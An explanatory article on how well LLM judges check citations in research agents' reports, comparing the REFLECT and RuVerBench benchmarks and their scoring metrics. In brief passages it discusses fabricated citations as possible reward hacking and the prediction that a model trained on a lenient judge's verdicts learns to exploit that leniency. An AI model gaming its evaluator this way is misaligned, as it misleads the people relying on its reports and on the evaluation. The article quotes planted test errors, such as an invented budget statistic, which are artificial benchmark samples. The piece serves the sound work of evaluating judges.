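# How well LLM judges verify evidence, and what reliability costs when choosing a judge model

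## What a judge model does when it checks evidence

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or gives a verdict on another model's output. Developers now use LLM judges to evaluate deep research agents, which are AI systems that search the web over many steps and then write a long report with citations. The judge checks the evidence by assessing whether the pages a report cites support the sentences that cite them.

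Published results on how well judges check evidence look inconsistent. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested 14 judge models on noticing an error that the researchers had planted in an agent's work, and none reached 55% overall accuracy. About a month later, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of 94.7 out of 100 for the best judge on yes-or-no questions about research reports. Comparing the two numbers requires knowing what each judge had to decide and which formula turned its verdicts into a score.

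### From a sentence to its source

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) uses a worked example in which a report describes the Taylor series, a standard tool for approximating functions, as "a finite sum of terms" and links to a free OpenStax calculus textbook. The description is wrong because a Taylor series has infinitely many terms, which is how the textbook defines it.

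Before a judge model can check a report's citations, software has to turn the report into claim-source pairs, each made of one statement and the source it cites. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this. A parser, which is ordinary code and not a language model, finds the links, splits the text into sentences and attaches the links to sentences. A second program fetches each linked page. The judge then receives the sentence and the page text, and returns 1 or 0 with a short explanation.

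These steps can cause errors that look the same as bad citations in the final tally. The parser treats a link at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it, so the judge may reject a sentence the link was never meant to support. For one of their checks, Onweller and colleagues also cut the page to 5,000 characters, which can remove the passage that supports the claim.

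### Four questions about one citation

A checker can ask four questions about the Taylor pair: whether the source exists, whether it is relevant (about the same subject as the claim), whether it supports the claim (its content bears the claim out), and whether the claim is true. A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the next. In the table, the false sentence stays the same and only the citation changes. Every row except the textbook is invented.

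| Source cited for "a finite sum of terms" | Exists? | Relevant? | Supports the claim? | Claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A link to a page that never existed | No | No | No | No |
| A real page about beekeeping | Yes | No | No | No |
| The OpenStax calculus textbook | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A student's notes that make the same mistake | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The reverse can also happen. If the report said "infinite" instead of "finite" but kept the beekeeping link, it would make a true claim with a worthless citation.

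Even checking whether a cited source exists requires deciding how wrong a reference can be before it counts as invented. The judge prompt in *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark of scientific references, checks only for existence and requires the titles of academic works to match word for word. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) counts a real paper with the wrong year as real, but a real title with a different paper's authors as fabricated, since no such work exists. Failing to find a source also doesn't prove that it doesn't exist. The automated lookup in that study agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it could not distinguish nonexistent citations from those outside its databases.

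Judges have more trouble distinguishing a source that supports a claim from one that is only on the same topic. In one version of the test in *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) changed only the page numbers in real legal citations, so each citation still pointed to a real, relevant case, but the cited page no longer supported the proposition. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort missed 40% of these mismatches in court opinions and 18% in briefs. Verma found that when models missed a mismatch, they had accepted topical overlap as support.

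Test designers also mix relevance with support. Leung and colleagues wrote a relevance prompt that has the judge check, among other things, whether the page provides supporting information for the claim, which the support question already covers. They identify this overlap as the most frequent source of disagreement between judges on relevance. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal research reports, has a stricter "applicability" check, which requires the source to support the specific claim and gives no credit for a shared topic.

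In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed that a source passage P supports a sentence s if an ordinary listener would agree to the statement "According to P, s". Their example is the claim that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source gives his birth date (25 February 1943) and the month of release (November 1968) but not his age. The claim still passes, because the reader only has to subtract. Checking support therefore takes more than matching strings, and whoever writes the judge's instructions has to decide how much inference to allow.

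Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left out truth because it also depends on the quality of the source. The support prompt in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of medical answers, also separates support from truth. The judge must use the quoted guideline passage as its only evidence, ignore outside knowledge, and choose the less generous verdict when it cannot decide between two. A judge following these rules would have to pass the student's notes in the table, regardless of what its training data contain about Taylor series.

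Checking whether a claim is true therefore requires evidence beyond the claim and the page it cites. Sometimes the missing fact is a date. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests judges on cited documents that a newer version may have replaced. A page can exist and support the claim word for word but no longer be in force. Labels in this literature can be misleading on this point. Onweller and colleagues call their support check "Fact Check" and its result "factual accuracy", though it compares a sentence with one page and cannot detect that the page is wrong.

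### Why developers use judges, and what they do with the verdicts

The main reason to give this work to a model is the time it would take people. The research reports in Peng and colleagues' benchmark average 7,100 tokens (word fragments), or about 5,000 words. Skilled workers spent around 500 hours labelling 2,458 yes-or-no questions about such reports and about coding agents' work, or about 12 minutes a question. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 systems on 100 tasks, which makes 1,700 reports. If each report had 50 citations and each citation took 12 minutes to check, people would need about 17,000 hours to check them all once. A citation may well take less time than that, but not so little that checking them all by hand becomes practical. Trajectories, which record an agent's reasoning steps, tool calls and tool results, are even longer than reports. The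 coding trajectories in Peng and colleagues' benchmark average 49,400 tokens.

According to *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic used a judge model because research output is free text that rarely has a single correct answer, so a conventional script cannot grade it. The judge graded hundreds of outputs on citation accuracy and several other criteria. Human testers still found problems that the automated evaluation had missed, including early agents' habit of choosing search-optimised content farms over academic PDFs. Checking only whether a source supports a claim would not have exposed this habit, because a content farm can support the claim too.

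Verdicts have three main uses. The first is ranking systems, which Wang and colleagues did by averaging the scores of two judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. The second is best-of-N selection, in which an agent produces several reports and the judge picks the one to keep. The third is reinforcement learning, in which the verdict serves as a reward and training pushes a model towards whatever output the judge scores highly.

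A judge's errors matter most when its verdicts are used to train a model. Leung and colleagues argue that if the judge passes bad citations, the model will learn to exploit that leniency, and if it rejects good ones, the model may learn to hedge or cite less. This is a plausible prediction, but they tested only the judges and did not train a model on the verdicts.

### How developers put the question

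A pointwise judge scores each item alone, say 7 out of 10. A pairwise judge sees two items and picks the better one. A yes-or-no judge decides whether an output meets a single criterion, usually one line of a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria that the judge scores separately. (Strictly speaking, yes-or-no judging is pointwise judging with only two scores available.)

*Time to REFLECT* matches pointwise scores with reward models and filtering, and pairwise choices with training on preferences. A pairwise verdict doesn't establish that a report's evidence is sound, because the better of two reports may still be full of bad citations. The order of presentation can also affect the result, so Wang and colleagues ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the reports the second time. Peng and colleagues chose yes-or-no verdicts because human labellers can reproduce them, whereas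 a graded scale needs extra design and much subjective calibration.

A judge can also score a whole report or trajectory at once, called holistic judging, or score one step or passage at a time, called fine-grained judging. Checking a claim against its source is fine-grained. In a pilot, Wang and colleagues asked strong judges for a single overall rating on a fixed scale, and the ratings agreed with human judgments less than 60% of the time. The judges tended to rate on a favourable overall impression, without the sentence-by-sentence reading that would have revealed errors.

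Anthropic reports a seemingly opposite result. Among the set-ups it tried, a single call to one judge, returning scores from 0.0 to 1.0 and a pass or fail, matched human judgments best. However, Anthropic gives no agreement figure and says the method was especially effective where the test question had a clear answer. For open-ended reports, the result from Wang and colleagues probably deserves more weight.

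### Scoring the judge on 100 citations

To test a judge, researchers give it items for which they already hold the correct verdict, the gold label. The name for this is meta-evaluation. Imagine 100 citations, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad, and a judge with these results:

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good citations | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Bad citations | 6 | 14 | 20 |
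| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

A false acceptance is a bad citation that the judge passes. The judge passes 6 of the 20 bad citations, so its false acceptance rate is 30%. A false alarm is a good citation that the judge rejects. It rejects 8 of the 80 good citations, so its false alarm rate is 10%. The common term "false positive" is best avoided because papers use it for opposite errors. Leung and colleagues use it for a bad citation that is accepted, but in Verma's test, which aims to detect bad citations, it means a good citation that is flagged.

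Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's success on good citations and its success on bad ones, here (0.90 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.80. Coin-flipping gets 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of passed citations that are good, 72/78) and recall (the share of good citations that pass, 72/80), which works out to:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 72}{2 \times 72 + 6 + 8} = 0.91$$

The 14 bad citations that the judge rightly rejected appear nowhere in that formula.

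Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement with the gold labels beyond what chance would produce. The judge agrees with them on 86 citations out of 100. A judge that passed 78% of citations at random would agree on 0.78 × 0.80 + 0.22 × 0.20 = 0.668 of them. Kappa is the gain over chance as a share of the largest possible gain:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.86 - 0.668}{1 - 0.668} = 0.58$$

Pass-rate drift is the share of items that the judge passes minus the share that should pass. Here it is 78% − 80% = −2 percentage points, even though 14 verdicts are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Drift therefore shows whether a judge leans lenient or strict, but it is a poor measure of how often the judge errs.

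Now add two more invented judges. One is strict, and the other passes everything without reading it.

| | Judge above | Strict judge | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good citations passed (of 80) | 72 | 60 | 80 |
| Bad citations passed (of 20) | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| False acceptance rate | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
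| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Pass-rate drift (points) | −2 | −18 | +20 |

The judge that passes everything gets an F1 of 0.89, higher than a judge that catches 18 of the 20 bad citations. But its kappa is 0, because kappa measures only agreement above chance. It would agree with the gold labels on 80 citations by chance, and it agrees on exactly 80.

F1 also depends on the mix of good and bad citations. Suppose the first judge keeps its two error rates but faces 20 good citations and 80 bad ones. Its F1 falls from 0.91 to 0.58 and its kappa from 0.58 to 0.42, while balanced accuracy stays at 0.80. The mix varies nearly this much in practice. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems that *DeepTRACE* audited, and from 39% to 77% across the frontier models that Onweller and colleagues tested. F1 scores from different test sets are therefore not directly comparable.

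*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends using balanced accuracy to choose a judge for comparing systems, because it determines how much of the true gap between them shows up in the judge's pass rates. Suppose 80% of one agent's citations are good, and 60% of another's. The first judge passes 90% of good citations and 30% of bad ones, so it reports pass rates of 78% and 66%. The agents stay in the right order, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. That is a factor of 0.6, which equals twice the judge's balanced accuracy minus one. With the judge that passes everything, both agents score 100% and the gap disappears.

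Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices between judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the judge that ranked systems best 75% of the time, against 62% for F1. The simulation drew judges' error rates uniformly at random, but real judges' rates are not distributed that way, so the size of the advantage may differ in practice. The argument for balanced accuracy also assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rate on every system. A judge that favours models from its own family can reverse a ranking even if its balanced accuracy is high. Balanced accuracy also gives both kinds of error equal weight. A judge with 30% false acceptances and 10% false alarms scores 0.80, the same as a judge with 10% false acceptances and 30% false alarms, but the difference would matter to a hospital checking a treatment summary.

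## REFLECT: judges asked to notice one planted error

REFLECT, the benchmark behind the 55% figure, measures whether a judge's score drops when work gets slightly worse. Researchers at Yale University and IBM Research published it in May 2026 in *Time to REFLECT*. Each item pairs a piece of a research agent's work (the reference) with a copy containing one planted error, and the judge succeeds if it scores the reference higher. Unlike the 100-citation example, which assumes that a judge passes or rejects each citation, REFLECT has no passing score, so it gives no false acceptance rate or false alarm rate.

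### How the researchers built the pairs

Earlier tests mostly compared judges with human preferences. A preference shows which report people liked, but not which faults the judge caught. When researchers plant an error, they know what they changed and where, so they can check whether the judge caught it.

REFLECT starts with trajectories from two research agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, and with final reports from DR Tulu and from DeepResearch Bench, a public set of research tasks. A language model received the definition of one type of error and a place to put it. It rewrote only that step or passage, so that a change in length or formatting would not give the error away. Automatic filters removed malformed pairs and pairs with no real change. Two annotators with graduate-level expertise in language processing then checked that each edited copy contained the intended error, that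 the original did not, and that the edit had caused no other major failure. Their agreement was high (kappa of 0.86).

The result was 472 pairs:

| Part of the work | Category | Planted errors | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (140) | Analysis | Reflection that doesn't improve the next search | 40 |
| | Structure | Searches that go round in circles | 29 |
| | Faithfulness | Invented evidence, or retrieved evidence left out | 71 |
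| Tool use (132) | Structure | The wrong tool for the job | 11 |
| | Faithfulness | Dropped constraints, wrong search terms or values, irrelevant results | 67 |
| | Groundedness | A source that doesn't support the claim, or a fact found in no source | 54 |
| Reports (200) | Relevance | Missing aspects of the question, or off-topic passages | 58 |
| | Faithfulness | Wrong citations, missing evidence, invented facts | 83 |
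| | Expression | Bad grammar, repetition, unclear wording | 30 |
| | Synthesis | Contradictions and gaps in reasoning | 29 |

In a report about machine learning in finance, the editor planted an error by swapping two citation numbers and changing nothing else. The original cites source [6] for the statement that the Black-Litterman model, a method of dividing money between investments, assumes the market portfolio is optimal, and source [7] for the next sentence, on how the model calculates expected returns. After the swap, both sentences are as true as before and both sources are still on the right subject, so only someone who knows what each source contains can be sure that the citations are wrong.

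Another planted error is in a report on crops enriched with selenium. The original says spraying leaves with selenate works well, but the copy says "selenite", a different selenium compound. A judge with some knowledge of agronomy could catch this without opening a source. It might also notice that the word is inconsistent with the rest of the report.

The references have faults of their own. The researchers checked only that the passage they planned to edit didn't already contain the intended error. Any other faults appear in both versions, so they shouldn't favour either one. But they may make the planted error harder to score, since a report with five bad citations might reasonably get the same mark with six.

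The annotators also had a much easier task than the judges. Their screen showed the two versions side by side, marked the changed words in colour and defined the intended error. The kappa of 0.86 shows that people agree about an error once someone has pointed it out. The researchers report no test of how often people would give the damaged version a lower score if they read the two separately, so there is no human score to compare with the judges'.

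Some of the planted errors are mild. The researchers also collected natural failures, to check that their categories matched real agent behaviour. Their natural example of poor expression is a report on Canada's autonomous weapons policy that collapses into strings of repeated words, while their planted example changes "admits" to "admit" in a sentence about differential equations. A planted example of incomplete coverage cuts an explanation of the Black-Litterman model from four sentences to two, and some readers would probably prefer the shorter version. A judge that misses errors like these might still catch natural failures.

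### How the judges scored

Six of the 14 judges had open weights and eight were proprietary. In the main test, each judge used a rubric to score the two versions separately, looking at the whole trajectory or report. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reference scored higher, for eight of the 14 judges.

| Judge | Reasoning errors | Tool-use errors | Report errors |
|---|---|---|---|
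| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4 | **54.5** | **47.5** |
| GPT-OSS-120B | **45.7** | 27.3 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.1 | 34.8 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 1.5 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 50.8 | 38.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3 | 53.0 | 35.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 | 43.2 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 28.0 | 32.5 |

The bold figures are the best in each column among all 14 judges. They come from small samples, with 95% Wilson intervals (a standard margin of error for such percentages) of 38% to 54% for reasoning, 46% to 63% for tool use and 41% to 54% for reports. These intervals account only for chance in which pairs were tested. The figures cover models released by spring 2026, and newer judges may do better.

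No judge was good at everything. GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for coding agents, led on tool use and reports but came fifth on reasoning errors. GPT-OSS-120B led on reasoning errors and came within a point of the top on reports, but it caught about half as many tool-use errors as GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Are evidence errors the hardest?

The abstract of *Time to REFLECT* describes the judges as especially poor at verifying evidence. The main support for this is that, within tool use, several frontier models easily caught "structure" errors but scored much lower on groundedness and faithfulness. However, the structure category has only 11 pairs, all in which the agent picked the wrong tool, while groundedness has 54.

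| Judge | Category | Reference scored higher | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Tool use, structure | 10 of 11 (90.9%) | 62–98% |
| GPT-5.4 | Tool use, groundedness | 20 of 54 (37.0%) | 25–50% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Tool use, structure | 7 of 11 (63.6%) | 35–85% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Tool use, groundedness | 25 of 54 (46.3%) | 34–59% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Reports, faithfulness | 43 of 83 (51.8%) | 41–62% |
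| GPT-5.3-Codex | Reports, relevance | 23 of 58 (39.7%) | 28–53% |

Eight of the 14 judges did better on structure than on groundedness, five did worse, and one scored zero on both. For GPT-5.4, the gap is too wide to explain by chance, even with only 11 pairs. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the best judge of tool use overall, the two intervals overlap almost completely.

The reports give the claim even less support. The best report judge scored higher on faithfulness (51.8%) than on relevance (39.7%), though these intervals overlap too. Faithfulness was the lowest-scoring of the four report categories for only two of the 14 judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Relevance was the lowest for seven and expression for five.

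The results for reasoning errors fit the claim better. GPT-OSS-120B, the best judge of these errors, scored 38.0% on faithfulness and 57.5% on analysis. Claude Opus 4.7 scored lower on analysis (15.0%) than on faithfulness (21.1%).

Judges did badly on evidence errors. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest groundedness score, 51.9%, and GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest faithfulness score in any part of the test, 59.7% on tool use. But judges did about as badly on most other errors, so REFLECT only weakly supports the idea that evidence errors are especially hard for them.

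The categories are also too broad to show how well judges check citations. The category for faithfulness in reports combines 26 wrong citations with 28 cases of missing evidence and 29 invented facts. The main results don't separate these errors, and the breakdown by error type covers only GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### A tie counts as a failure

A judge gets credit for a pair only if it scores the reference higher than the damaged copy. If it gives both 4 out of 5, it fails the pair, just as it would if it scored the damaged copy higher.

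Let *t* be the share of pairs on which a judge gives equal scores, and *p* the share of the remaining pairs on which it favours the reference. Then:

$$\text{score} = (1 - t)\,p$$

Suppose a judge ties on 60% of pairs and is right on 90% of the rest. Its score is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which would put it between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 on reports, despite its 90% accuracy when it doesn't tie.

Because ties count as wrong, the usual comparison with coin-flipping doesn't work. A judge that scored at random, on a scale fine enough to avoid ties, would get about 50%, which is more than any of the 14 judges got on reports or on reasoning errors. A judge that gave everything 4 out of 5 would get 0%. Qwen3-32B got 0 out of 140 on reasoning errors, almost certainly because it gave nearly every pair equal scores. Random guessing without ties would have been right about 70 times.

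The rule can also favour an erratic judge over a steady one. If the judge with 60% ties had just enough random noise added to its scores to break every tie, half of those ties would break the right way by chance. The judge's own score would rise from 36% to 66%, although it would be no better at noticing errors.

Tie rates would show how much of the failure is of this kind, but the researchers didn't publish them. Outsiders couldn't easily work them out either, because in June 2026 the page for *Time to REFLECT* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, linked to no dataset. The scores give only loose limits on the tie rates. If a judge is right at least half the time when it has a preference, *p* lies between 0.5 and 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's score of 47.5% on reports then means that it tied on between 5% and 52.5% of pairs. If it tied on 5%, its preferences were no better than guesses,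 and if it tied on 52.5%, they were all correct. For Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 35.0%, the tie rate lies between 30% and 65%.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that tie rates can be high. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores. On 7,000 pairs of answers, it tied 59.8% of the time and agreed with the reference labels on 75.2% of the rest, which would score about 30% under REFLECT's rule. When the same model saw both answers together and chose between them, it tied 3.9% of the time and agreed on 81.1% of the rest, which would score about 78%.

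In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave equal scores to answers that the reference labels ranked differently. When it compared the answers in those pairs directly, it was 78.5% accurate, so it could detect a difference in many of the pairs it had scored as ties.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes a similar problem in 12 judge models. Their scores bunched near the top of the scale. Preferred answers often scored above 8 out of 10, and rejected ones scored only slightly lower. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 70B gave the preferred answer a strictly higher score only 50.1% of the time.

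Developers may be able to fix part of the problem by changing how they read the score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares taking a single whole-number score with averaging all the scores a judge might give, weighted by their probability. Averaging was more accurate because the single scores produced ties. When the single scores differed, they were about as accurate as the averages. For most ways of picking a single score, using a scale with 99 levels instead of 9 also greatly reduced ties.

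None of this proves that REFLECT's judges noticed the planted errors and gave equal marks anyway. A REFLECT pair differs in one place, whereas two chatbot answers usually differ throughout. Landesberg found that direct comparison was 66.3% accurate when the two answers were close in quality and 94.1% accurate when they were far apart. A tie on the swapped citation numbers could well mean that the judge missed the swap. The judge could also have noticed it and not thought that one wrong citation justified deducting a whole mark, which is a defensible view of a long report.

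### What the judges saw, and what the prompts asked for

A judge that has only the report can't tell that citations [6] and [7] are swapped, except by guessing from the titles in the reference list. If the judge had only the report, it was right to give equal scores.

REFLECT does not say whether the report judges saw the source texts, and the five judge prompts it includes are all for trajectories. The trajectory judges probably saw the search results, because one of their prompts required them to check whether claims were consistent with the retrieved evidence.

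The printed prompts also don't tell the judge to look for an error; they ask it to rate quality. For whole trajectories, the judge gives a score from 1 to 5 on each of four criteria: whether the reasoning flows logically, whether claims match the evidence, whether the work contains specific facts and numbers, and whether the answer combines its sources well. The judge's overall score is the average of the four.

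A planted error can earn marks under this rubric. In one example of invented evidence, the agent is working out how to explain marginal tax rates, and the editor inserts a made-up Congressional Budget Office finding that over 60% of taxpayers get their rate wrong. A judge that suspects the claim should take a mark off for evidence. But the claim also includes a specific number, which earns marks under the rubric. If the two changes cancel out, the average stays the same and the judge fails.

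(The same insertion leaves a visible scar, because it splits the phrase "U.S. federal taxes" in two. A judge could mark the copy down for the broken sentence without suspecting the statistic, and REFLECT would count that as a success.)

The rubric for single steps has even less to do with evidence. Its criteria are whether the step is relevant, whether the agent carried it out well, and whether it adds meaningful new information. Invented evidence can appear to meet all three. Some of the judges' failures on evidence may therefore come from prompts that didn't tell them to check it. Judges score much higher in tests that give them a narrower question.

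### Judging one step or passage at a time

The largest improvement came from showing the judge less. The researchers gave four models a single step or passage to score in place of the whole trajectory or report. With a rubric, the results were:

| Judge | Trajectory, whole | Trajectory, one step | Report, whole | Report, one passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 | 20.0 | 14.5 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 21.4 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
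| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 55.7 | 38.0 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 55.4 | 32.5 | 56.9 |

The scores for whole trajectories match those for the 140 reasoning errors, so this comparison seems to leave out tool use. If so, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 26 more of the 140 pairs when it scored one step at a time. Every model improved on both kinds of work, with and without a rubric, though GPT-5.4 gained only 2.8 points on reports without one. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both passed 55%, so the ceiling in the paper's abstract applies to holistic judging, not to every method the researchers tried.

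How useful this gain is depends on who chose the step being judged. The prompt for trajectories contains the user's question, all the steps up to some point, and one candidate next step. The researchers don't explain how they picked that candidate, or how they would combine the scores of many steps into one. But they say fine-grained judging helps with local errors because it makes the altered step or passage "directly visible", so they probably showed the judge the place they had edited.

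Someone checking a new report doesn't know where the errors are, so they would have to run the judge on every passage, and each one adds a chance of a false alarm. Suppose a report has 20 sound passages and the judge wrongly flags 5% of sound passages. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. REFLECT can't show how common false alarms are in practice, because it never asks a judge to decide whether a passage is acceptable. It only compares the passage with a better version, which the user of a new report doesn't have.

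Checking every step of a trajectory would also make the judge read far more text, because each prompt repeats all the earlier steps. For 20 steps of equal length, the judge would read 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps' worth, compared with 20 if it read the whole trajectory once. REFLECT's gains of 17 to 31 points for the two strongest judges are therefore probably closer to an upper limit than to what a user would get from one extra call.

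Fewer ties may also explain some of the gain. One altered sentence is a much larger share of a short passage than of a long report, so it is more likely to move the score by a whole mark. Without tie rates, we can't separate this effect from better detection.

Showing the judge less helped with only some kinds of error. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, fine-grained judging worked best on local failures, such as missing evidence or a repeated search. Repetition is easy to spot in this format because the prompt includes the earlier steps. Holistic judging was better at catching shallow reflection and passages that drifted off topic, which may look fine until a reader compares them with the whole task.

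### Rubrics and written reasoning

REFLECT also compared rubrics with a single overall score. On reports, rubrics helped all four models tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the most, rising from 23.2% to 56.9% when judging one passage at a time. GPT-5.4 rose from 34.8% to 55.3% in the same setting. These two models therefore lost most of the benefit of fine-grained judging on reports without a rubric.

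Rubrics had mixed results on trajectories. A rubric raised GPT-5.4's score from 22.9% to 37.1% when it judged whole trajectories, but made almost no difference when it judged single steps (56.4% without, 55.7% with). Qwen3-32B's score on single steps fell from 34.3% to 21.4% with a rubric.

The researchers' explanation is that errors in final reports match the parts of a rubric well, while a long trajectory gives a weak judge too much to keep track of. That is plausible, but the scoring scale may also matter. Without a rubric, the judge gives one whole number from 1 to 10. With the rubric for whole trajectories, it gives four marks from 1 to 5, and their average can take 17 different values, which should mean fewer ties. Fewer ties can't be the full explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whole trajectories slightly worse with the rubric (24.1%) than without it (25.0%).

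Asking the judge to write out its reasoning before scoring had a smaller and less consistent effect. It increased the benefit of rubrics mainly for the stronger judges and mainly on reports. On trajectories, it helped only sometimes. The printed prompt asks for two or three sentences on the strengths and weaknesses of the work, which leaves little room to check a long trajectory claim by claim. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that reason at length before answering.

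### Picking the best of several candidates

To imitate best-of-N selection, the researchers put each reference in a group with four to seven damaged copies, each with a different error. The judge succeeded only if the reference scored strictly higher than every copy. Accuracy was lower than with single pairs, and it fell most for trajectories.

Some of that fall comes from the task itself. A judge that scored at random without ties would be right half the time with two candidates, 20% of the time with five and 12.5% with eight. A single tie with any of the copies also fails the whole group. A lower score with more candidates therefore doesn't necessarily mean the judge became worse at telling good work from bad.

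All the candidates in a REFLECT group are nearly identical, so a judge that chooses wrongly picks a report with only one extra error. A real agent's candidates can differ in every sentence, so a wrong choice can be much worse.

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on reports that different systems had written in answer to the same question. GPT-4.1 picked the best report 91.9% of the time when choosing from two, 60.1% from three and 57.6% from four. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such decline, scoring 81.9%, 91.3% and 81.3%. The sets aren't equally hard, and there were only 33 groups of four, so the trend for any one model is uncertain. Judges also did better when they compared reports directly than when they scored each one alone, which agrees with Landesberg's result on chatbot answers.

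Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 24.5% on REFLECT's reports, a sharp contrast with Liu and colleagues' result. But Liu and colleagues took their gold labels from rubrics about coverage, insight, readability and following instructions, and a judge can do well on those without checking any citations. Their result shows only that judges can often tell a better report from a worse one when the reports differ throughout.

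Even then, picking the best answer from separate scores can work poorly. In Landesberg's test on chatbot answers, GPT-5 picked the best of four only 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Its picks achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

### Cost and accuracy

The researchers estimated the cost of running each setting on the full benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens by the model's price. Among the proprietary models, more expensive settings usually scored higher. The best results came from expensive settings in which the judge compared two versions and wrote out its reasoning before answering. Judging trajectories gave less accuracy for the money than judging reports, because trajectories are long and were still hard for the judges to assess.

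This trend mixes the price of the model with the price of the method. For direct comparison, the researchers ran each pair once in each order, so the judge read every report twice. Written reasoning adds more tokens. A developer could use these methods with a cheap model. Direct comparison probably also reduces ties, so some of the extra accuracy may come from the scoring rule.

When the method stays the same, paying for a larger model doesn't reliably get you a better judge of reports. GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights are free to download, scored 46.5% (95% interval 40% to 53%), and GPT-5-mini, a small model, scored 43.5% (37% to 50%). Claude Opus 4.7 scored 35.0% (29% to 42%). GPT-5.3-Codex came first with 47.5%, but its lead over GPT-OSS-120B is only two pairs out of 200. The cost estimates cover only proprietary models, so they leave out GPT-OSS-120B.

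Tool use is the exception. GPT-OSS-120B scored 27.3% and GPT-5-mini 34.8%, while GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 all scored above 50%. Developers have a better reason to try a larger model for checking how an agent searched than for checking only the finished report.

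## RuVerBench: judges asked one yes-or-no question about a report

The score of 94.7 out of 100 comes from RuVerBench, which researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent released in June 2026. In RuVerBench, a judge decides whether one piece of work meets one criterion. GPT-5.4, which succeeded on 38.0% of REFLECT's report pairs, scores 91.4 on RuVerBench's reports. A RuVerBench judge answers yes or no instead of giving a score, so it can't produce a tie, and the criterion specifies what to look for.

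### How the researchers built the test

Each of the 2,458 items contains an output, one criterion and a verdict from human annotators. The output is a research report in 1,615 items and a coding agent's trajectory in the other 843. Peng and colleagues took the criteria from existing benchmarks. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that one of these benchmarks, *ResearchRubrics*, took more than 2,800 hours of human work and has over 2,500 criteria written by experts.

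A hired team, which had scored above 90% in a pilot, and an internal group each labelled every item. Neither group saw the other's labels or the judges' verdicts. They agreed on 90.4% of items (kappa of 0.808). For the other 235 or so, the researchers checked the output again and decided the label themselves.

The outputs meet the criterion in 39% of the report items and 83% of the coding items. Peng and colleagues calculate balanced accuracy separately for four categories of criterion and average the results, so a judge that always answers yes scores 50 on both reports and coding.

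### What the judges could check

For reports, the judge receives the user's question, the report and the criterion, and decides whether the report covers the criterion. A paraphrase counts as coverage. The prompt doesn't include the pages the report cites. The human annotators didn't read those pages either, because they were instructed to use only the supplied material and not to open links in it.

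The researchers also removed criteria that depended on missing outside information. For example, "Use the most up-to-date information" stays in only if the task specifies a source or date to check against. This makes the labels reproducible, but it means no item tests whether a source supports a claim.

Suppose the criterion is "States that a Taylor series has infinitely many terms". A judge can pass a report that states this and fail one that says "finite" without knowing any mathematics or checking a textbook, because the criterion contains the right answer. The correct report passes even if its link leads to an unrelated page. A developer checking the citations in a new report doesn't have the right answers to compare it against.

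The Facts category, which covers 30% of the report items, therefore mostly measures whether a judge can find an expected fact in about 5,000 words of text. A high score doesn't show that the cited sources support the report.

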